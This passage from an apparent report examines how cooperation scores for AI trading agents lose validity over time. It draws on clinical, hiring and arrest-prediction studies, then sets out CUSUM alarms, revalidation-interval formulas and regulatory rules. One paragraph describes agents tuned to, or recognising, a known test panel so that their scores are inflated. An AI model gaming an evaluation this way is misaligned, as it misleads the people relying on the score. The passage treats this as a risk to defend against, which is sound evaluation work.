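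Van Calster and colleagues describe a larger gap for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Its ranking accuracy varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

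Level drift is the easiest kind of error to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, where re-estimating the baseline risk restores calibration, from structural drift, where the predictors' weights change. In Polish intensive-care data from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Yet a model built on earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk and mainly needed a new baseline, because the changes in its components partly cancelled out. In cooperation scores, level drift occurs when harsher partners lower every agent's rate by the same amount.

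Ranking accuracy is not always as stable. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use. The table shows ranking accuracy and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

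| System | Ranking: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

After six months, the slope had dropped by 0.13 in systems A and B, but ranking accuracy had dropped by only 0.01. System D had the smallest loss in slope and the largest loss in ranking accuracy. A tester who tracked only one measure would have underestimated the decay of at least one system.

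In Kopanitsa's study, the decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. If this carries over to AI agents, a platform that delays messages or hides part of an agent's deal history could reduce a score's validity more than a moderate change of partners would. These associations don't establish the cause, though, and they come from a single organisation.

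### Selection tests over time

Hiring research measures validity as a correlation, so it tests directly whether rankings last. *Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) collected 54 sequences in which a test predicted the same people's performance at three or more later times. The tasks ranged from reaction-time exercises to flying, and the periods from eight minutes to almost 22 years. The correlation fell in 44 of the sequences, and the average change across all 54 was a drop of 0.15. It also fell in all 23 additional sequences in which early performance or ability predicted later results on the same measure.

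The falls looked larger after Hulin and colleagues corrected for unreliable measurements and for changes in how much people's performance varied. With both corrections, the median fall was 0.29. But they could make both in only 14 cases, and one corrected fall was 1.21, which is possible only if a strong positive correlation turned negative. I think the uncorrected average is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

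Not every predictor lost validity over time. Across more than 20 law schools, undergraduate grades predicted third-year results about as well as first-year results, while the admission test's validity declined over the three years of study. Two predictors of the same outcome can lose validity at different rates, so cooperation scores are unlikely to share a single decay rate.

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the sequences came from field studies that paired a selection test with an outcome. They considered the correlations between successive performances mostly irrelevant to selection. They also pointed out that strict entry criteria had excluded much relevant data. Hulin and colleagues had described field studies as well represented, so the dispute is partly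 about which studies resemble hiring. The objections limit how far the average fall generalises to real jobs, but they don't explain why so many of the sequences declined.

A later study, *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018), used a crossed design to separate two possible causes. It compared old and recent test scores as predictors of the same year's grades, using up to four years of high-school students' scores and four years of the same students' college grades. Changes in what determined good performance from one college year to the next mattered much more than the age of the scores, which made only a modest difference.

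A frozen agent is an extreme version of this case. Its abilities don't change, so repeating the original test would hardly improve the forecast.

Hulin and colleagues also discuss competition as an explanation. People who see that they are behind their group may try harder, while those ahead may relax, so the initial ranking fades. The selected group can still perform better than the people who were not selected. Something similar could happen among purchasing agents if their owners adjust them towards what competitors do. The scores would then stop predicting which agent in the market is most cooperative, even if all of them still cooperated more than the agents buyers had rejected.

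### Arrest predictions across generations

Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They built models to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 from information such as sex, family poverty and self-control. They trained the models on those born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to those born in the mid-1990s. Arrests had fallen widely in the meantime.

| Model | Ranking: older group | Ranking: younger group | Overprediction: younger group |
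|---|---|---|---|
| Six classic risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 89% |
| 35 features | 0.730 | 0.712 | 56% |

A new baseline would not have been enough here, unlike in most of the hospital studies, because the predictors' relationship to arrest had changed. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger one. Adding arrests at age 17 or 18 as a predictor reduced the overprediction but did not remove it.

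The rankings changed too. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger group once with models trained on the older group and once with models trained on the younger group itself. On average, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were also in that quarter of the other. The team attributes this to social change because different methods agreed much better within the older group, where the overlap was 65% to 98%. But those methods all learned from the same data, so that comparison leaves out sampling error. The younger group's estimates were also less precise, with standard errors about 1.5 times as large, and some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise.

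An earlier analysis of the same data, which Montana and colleagues cite, found that changes in criminal behaviour and in policing contributed about equally to the differences in arrests between generations. Part of the change was therefore in how the outcome was recorded, since an arrest record depends on the police as well as the person. A recorded cooperation rate can similarly depend on the judge model as well as the agent.

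### Whether rankings of AI agents would outlast calibration

In the hospital studies, ranking usually stayed accurate longer than calibration, because much of the change raised or lowered everyone's risk together. In the arrest study, both deteriorated within a generation. The hiring studies don't test calibration, but they show that rankings can become less accurate even when nobody relies on exact predicted rates. A company that uses cooperation scores only to rank agents therefore can't assume that its scores will stay valid.

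Rankings of AI agents may be less durable than rankings of patients, because an agent's cooperation is partly a response to its partner, whereas one patient's kidney injury rarely depends on how another patient behaves. In Huynh and colleagues' experiments, extreme scripted partners changed the models' ranking, while most real models hardly changed one another's contributions. The ranking could fail as early as the calibration if new partners differ from the old ones as much as those scripts did, but both could last if the difference is as small as it was among most of the real models.

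Hospital predictions involve some feedback. Van Calster and colleagues note that a risk model can prompt treatment that prevents the events it predicts, which makes its predictions look wrong. But patients don't use one another's scores to choose whom to deal with, whereas exploiters on a trading platform might.

The measured rates of decay don't apply to agents either. Davis and colleagues followed their models over nine years, during which the injury rate changed by 1.5 percentage points. The leading models on OpenRouter changed completely within six months. If decay depends on how much the partners change rather than how much time passes, we can't convert a hospital's yearly rate into a rate for agents without first measuring how differently the new partners behave.

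## Deciding when to revalidate

Nobody has measured how fast cooperation scores lose validity, so a company has to use rough estimates and what it can observe to decide when to revalidate its agent. It can retest on fixed dates, after events such as a major model release, or when the agent's own interactions trigger an alarm.

Revalidating on fixed dates is easy to plan, but partners change in bursts, and a quarterly test may fall a week before a popular new agent is released. Checks at long intervals can also find problems very late. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe German hospitals that report their treatment results once a year, and up to a year and a half can pass between a treatment and any intervention.

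Testing in response to events avoids some of this delay, if the company knows which events matter. A new model that accounts for 3% of an agent's interactions can move the agent's score by at most 3 percentage points, however differently the agent treats it. A company that tolerates an error of 5 points can therefore wait until new models together account for 5% of interactions. A platform's rule change can affect every interaction at once, so it makes sense to test before the rule takes effect. But many changes are unannounced, such as a supplier rewriting its negotiator's prompt.

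### An alarm on the partner mix

To build an alarm on the partner mix, the tester records each partner type's share at validation and compares it with the share in recent interactions. All numbers in this example are invented:

| Partner type | Share at validation | Share last month | Cooperation rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Firm | 30% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Aggressive | 20% | 25% | 0.50 |
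| Untested | 0% | 10% | unknown |

The shares differ by 10, 5, 5 and 10 points, and half their sum gives a distance D of 0.15 between the two mixes. D would also be 0.15 if 15% of interactions had moved from lenient to firm partners, but that would lower the score by only 1.5 points, so the tester should also calculate how the change affects the forecast. The tested types now contribute 0.685, and the untested ones add between 0 and 0.10. The present score therefore lies between 0.685 and 0.785 if the agent still treats the old types as before. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would go off because the lower end is more than 10 points below the validation score of 0.79.

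Small samples differ somewhat from the validated mix by chance. Even if the mix of the three original types had not changed, the average distance for a sample of 100 interactions would be about 0.05. With twenty equally common types, it would be about 0.17. A tester can set a threshold by drawing many simulated samples from the validated mix and finding the distance that only 5% of them exceed.

Companies often don't know which agents their own agent is dealing with. A log may show a supplier's account name but not the model or prompt behind it, and even a model name can refer to different versions over time. If a company can identify only 40% of its agent's counterparts and finds no change among them, the other 60% may still have changed completely.

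### An alarm on observed cooperation

An alarm on the agent's own behaviour works without knowing the partners' identities. The company needs a consistent way to judge whether the agent cooperated in each episode, meaning each separate dealing. It could then compare the cooperation rates of two periods, but this takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each period needs

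n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 episodes.

An agent that closes 50 deals a month would take almost six months to collect the required 290 or so episodes. The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. If the agent deals with each partner ten times, and outcomes with the same partner correlate at 0.3, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 1,070 episodes.

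Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, warn that pooling results over time can delay detection. They recommend a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the tester updates after every case. Hubig and colleagues give the version for yes-or-no outcomes:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + W(t)).

Here C(t) is the running total after episode t, and W(t) is the weight of that episode's outcome. To detect a fall in cooperation from 80% to 70%, a defection has weight ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.405 and a cooperative choice has weight ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.134. These weights are in a ratio of about 3 to −1, so the tester can add 3 points for each defection and subtract 1 for each cooperative choice. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of cooperation could offset a later decline.

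If the agent cooperates, defects, cooperates twice and then defects twice, the total goes 0, 3, 2, 1, 4, 7. At a cooperation rate of 80% the total tends to fall by 0.2 points per episode, and at 70% it tends to rise by 0.2. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. The table shows how many independent episodes this takes on average, calculated for the weights 3 and −1 and a starting total of zero.

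| Actual cooperation rate | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 555 | 2,650 |
| 75% | 150 | 325 |
| 70% | 70 | 118 |
| 60% | 31 | 48 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 makes false alarms almost five times rarer but adds 48 episodes to the time it takes to detect a fall to 70%. For an agent with 300 episodes a month, the higher threshold produces a false alarm about every nine months and detects the fall after about twelve days.

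Hubig and colleagues argue that averages like these are a poor guide for setting a threshold because the time to an alarm varies so much. They instead simulate many sequences of a fixed length in which nothing has changed and record the highest total in each. To get a 5% chance of a false alarm over that length, the tester sets the threshold at the total that only 5% of the sequences exceed.

No threshold makes up for too few cases. In most runs of Hubig and colleagues' simulations, charts for small hospitals (seven cases a year) failed to signal a real decline. Monitoring an agent that makes a few large purchases a year would have the same problem.

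### Telling a new mix from new behaviour

A plain CUSUM can go off either because harsher partners have become more common or because the agent treats the same partners worse. If the tester knows the partners' types, they can tell these causes apart by adjusting the weights for each partner, as hospitals do for each patient's risk. In the formula fitted in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, for example, a patient's predicted risk of death rises from about 2.5% to 20% as a standard risk score goes from 0 to 30. A high-risk patient's death is less surprising, so it adds less to the total.

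For agents, the expected rates come from the partner profile. Suppose the agent normally defects against 10% of mild partners and 60% of tough ones, and the tester wants to know if its odds of defecting have doubled. Hubig and colleagues' formula gives these weights:

| Partner | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Tough | −0.47 | +0.22 |

If tough partners become more common but the agent treats them as before, the adjusted total still tends to fall after each episode. So if only the plain alarm goes off, reweighting the old results may be enough. If the adjusted alarm also goes off, the profile is probably out of date and the tester needs new observations.

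Software engineers already use CUSUM alarms on language-model agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies them to failures in an agent's tasks, not to cooperation. More generally, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models as detecting when their behaviour changes, with limits on false alarms and delay.

Testers also have to decide whether to compare new results with a fixed baseline, the original validation, or with a moving baseline of recent results. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*) found that alarms with a fixed baseline go off when agents are only learning from their surroundings, whereas alarms with a moving baseline can miss a change that is slow enough. The fixed baseline is better for a cooperation score, because a score of 0.80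 is wrong once the agent's cooperation rate has fallen to 70%, even if harmless learning caused the fall. Testers should move the baseline only after a new validation.

### How often to test by the calendar

A company with few episodes may have to rely on fixed dates. The best interval depends on what a test costs and how quickly an outdated score causes losses, for example by leading the company to let an agent buy without approval when it no longer should. Suppose each revalidation costs C and brings the loss back to zero, after which the monthly loss grows by g every month. Over T months the total loss is gT²/2, so the average monthly cost, including the test, is

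C/T + gT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + g/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2C/g).

The inputs below are illustrative and could be in dollars.

| Cost of a test (C) | Monthly growth in loss (g) | Best interval | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 2.8 months | 14,100 |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 4.0 months | 20,000 |
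| 20,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 months | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 2.8 months | 28,300 |

Doubling one input changes the best interval by only about 40%, because of the square root. The cost also changes fairly little near the best interval. With the inputs in the first row, testing every two months or every four costs 15,000 a month, only 6% more than the minimum, so a company that misjudges g by a factor of two loses little. Testing every six months would cost 18,300 a month, 30% more than the minimum.

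Steady growth is a poor description if losses come from rare, sudden shifts, such as the release of a popular negotiating agent that exploits the company's own. Suppose harmful shifts occur at a rate of λ per month, and each costs L per month until the next test. A shift is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts T/2 months before the test. The average monthly loss is about λLT/2, which is the earlier formula with g replaced by λL:

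T = √(2C/(λL)).

With one shift every six months and a monthly loss of 30,000, λL is 5,000 and the interval is again 2.8 months. Doubling either the shift rate or the loss shortens it to 2.0 months. But the formula assumes that a second shift rarely arrives before the next test. If a second shift adds nothing to the loss, an exact calculation gives 3.4 months, or 2.7 if shifts are twice as common and 2.3 if the monthly loss is twice as large. The same calculation also shows that, with the original inputs, testing on fixed dates is not worthwhile once a test costs more than L/λ = 180,000.

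Using the same inputs, the table roughly compares revalidating on fixed dates with revalidating in response to events and alarms. It assumes that each harmful shift lowers the cooperation rate from 80% to 70%, that tests take no time, and that the CUSUM threshold is 30.

| Rule | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Test every 3.4 months | 13,000 |
| Test after every major event, one in three of them harmful | 10,000 |
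| CUSUM alarm, 300 episodes a month | 7,600 |
| CUSUM alarm, 60 episodes a month | 13,600 |

The alarm costs the least for a busy agent, but slightly more than fixed dates for an agent with 60 episodes a month, because at that volume it takes about two months to detect a shift. The figure for events assumes that every harmful shift is announced. If a quarter are not, those shifts go unnoticed until the next event, and the cost rises to about 12,000. These results depend heavily on the inputs, but suggest that a company should choose its rule partly by how many episodes its agent has.

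### How long a test covers the market

The interval formulas require an estimate of losses, which a company may not have. It can instead set a limit on the share of interactions with partners its agent has never been tested against. If a fraction m of the remaining interactions with tested partners moves to untested ones each month, the untested share after t months is

u(t) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ.

Solving for the time at which it reaches a limit u gives

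t = ln(1 − u) / ln(1 − m).

| Monthly move to untested partners (illustrative) | 20% untested after | 40% untested after | 50% untested after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 months | 4.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 20% | 1.0 month | 2.3 months | 3.1 months |

Doubling the monthly rate roughly halves the time, while doubling the limit from 20% to 40% slightly more than doubles it. In the OpenRouter figures that Demirer and colleagues collected, 60% of tokens in December 2025 went to models that had not existed in February, which implies a rate of at least 9% a month. Tokens are a rough proxy for interactions, so this shows only that 10% is not absurd.

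A company that needs certainty must test sooner. For an agent that scored 0.9 and must stay above 0.8, the limit given earlier is 11% untested partners. If 10% of its partners are replaced each month, the agent reaches that limit in about five weeks. The company can then test the agent with only the new partners instead of repeating the whole validation.

### Lessons from retraining

Machine learning engineers face a similar choice when a model's predictions get worse. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure the total cost of a schedule as

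α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

The number α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. If α is 0.1, retraining recovers its cost when it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points for one period, or by 2 points for five periods.

Their method, called UPF, forecasts how accurate the existing model and possible retrained ones will be in later periods. It uses a simple regression on when each model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two and how far the data have shifted. It also estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. It then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of keeping the old model. Both costs are pessimistic estimates, set so that the forecast gives a 95% chance that the actual cost will be lower.

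Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets and two synthetic ones. The real ones cover electricity prices, flight delays, fake restaurant reviews, game reviews and photographs of wild animals. UPF had the lowest cost over a range of values of α on six of the seven datasets, with a clear lead on the animal photographs and a negligible one on the restaurant reviews. On flight delays, an earlier method that also considers cost, CARA, did slightly better. The electricity results show why cost matters:

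| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN shift detector, 5% setting | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The shift detector triggers the same number of retrainings whatever they cost, because it responds only to changes in the data. An alarm on an agent's partner mix has the same weakness. A statistically clear change may be too small to justify a test, so a company should consider its costs when setting the alarm's threshold.

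Retraining can improve a model's predictions directly, but retesting doesn't change the agent. A new test is worth its cost only if the result might change a decision, such as whether the agent may buy without approval. Suppose that if the agent has fallen below the required level, relying on its old score would cost the company 30,000 a month for three months before the company could notice. A test that costs 20,000 is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent has fallen below that level is more than 20,000/90,000, or 22%.

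Regol and colleagues also assume that new labelled data arrive in every period, so engineers can see how the current model is doing before they decide. For an agent with few recorded outcomes, the test may be the only way to see how it is doing. Their main experiments start with several earlier models and datasets from which to learn a pattern. A company that has validated its agent only once has no such record, so the simpler interval formulas are a more realistic starting point.

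### A small panel between full tests

Testers can save work by combining frequent small tests with occasional full ones. For example, they could run the agent against a standing panel of twelve partners every month and repeat the full validation only if the results change by more than a set amount.

With the earlier illustrative inputs, suppose a monthly panel test costs 2,000, detects a harmful shift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A shift lasts about three quarters of a month on average before the panel detects it. This approach costs about 10,100 a month on average, compared with 13,000 for full tests on fixed dates. If each panel test cost 5,000, it would no longer be cheaper.

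This calculation assumes that a shift missed one month still has an 80% chance of being detected the next. The assumption fails if the panel has no partner of the type that has become common, because every panel test would then miss the shift. The panel therefore needs new partners regularly, and a full validation is needed now and then even if nothing has triggered one.

Replacing the whole panel at once can shift an agent's score even if the agent and the market stay the same. In the earlier invented example, agents' responses to particular partners had a variance of 0.04. Replacing all twelve partners with others from the same population would typically move the panel average by about 8 percentage points, while replacing only three would move it by about 4. A tester can remove this source of error by comparing results separately for the nine partners that remain. If those nine behave as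 they did before, a large change in the agent's cooperation with them suggests that the agent now treats familiar partners differently.

Developers can also train for a known panel, and they can inflate a score without meaning to. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of an agent that are equally cooperative overall but suit the twelve panel partners differently. With the same variance, the best version would score about 11 percentage points above its true average by luck. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because versions of a single agent are likely to resemble one another, but an agent that recognised the panel partners could gain far more.

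Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some partners secret. If an agent does much better with the public partners than with the secret ones, and the two groups are otherwise similar, its developer has probably tuned it to the public ones. But secrecy makes a score harder for outsiders to check, and a partner stops being secret once developers can read transcripts of its games. A reasonable compromise is to publish partners when they leave the panel, so that others can check past scores without seeing the next test.

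### What current rules require

AI developers already retest their models, but mainly for catastrophic risks rather than cooperation. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. It also updates a report covered by EU law if it has reason to think that the grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations within OpenAI's own systems, and serious incidents. Between updates, OpenAI may run "light touch" evaluations to check whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

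None of these examples involves a change in other companies' agents. At the six-monthly review, OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and an unchanged agent with new partners meets that condition. Still, new partners could lead to a lighter test if OpenAI had reason to believe that they materially changed the model's risks. These rules may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

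Anthropic relies more on regular dates. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company has committed to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. A report is due even if the models haven't changed, so Anthropic has a regular opportunity to consider new conditions. But the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover what an AI system can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and not how it treats other agents.

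Anthropic's experience also shows that a short interval can lower the quality of tests. Anthropic (2026) explains that it completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its teams had used the extra time to improve them. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The interval formulas leave out this effect because they treat test quality as constant, however often the company tests.

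The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring attention to an agent's partners. Article 72, as amended to July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 72*), requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk AI systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime. Where relevant, this must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". The Commission's *Recital 155* page adds that these systems include other devices and software.

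So a provider of a high-risk agent may have to examine what happens when the agent's counterparts change, even if the agent itself does not. Article 72 requires monitoring and analysis, but it does not require the provider to repeat any particular test, and it sets no interval. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could be more specific. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring, and an agent that buys packaging probably would not qualify. A manufacturer that wants its purchasing agent retested when suppliers replace their negotiators would have to arrange this itself, for example in its contract with the agent's developer.
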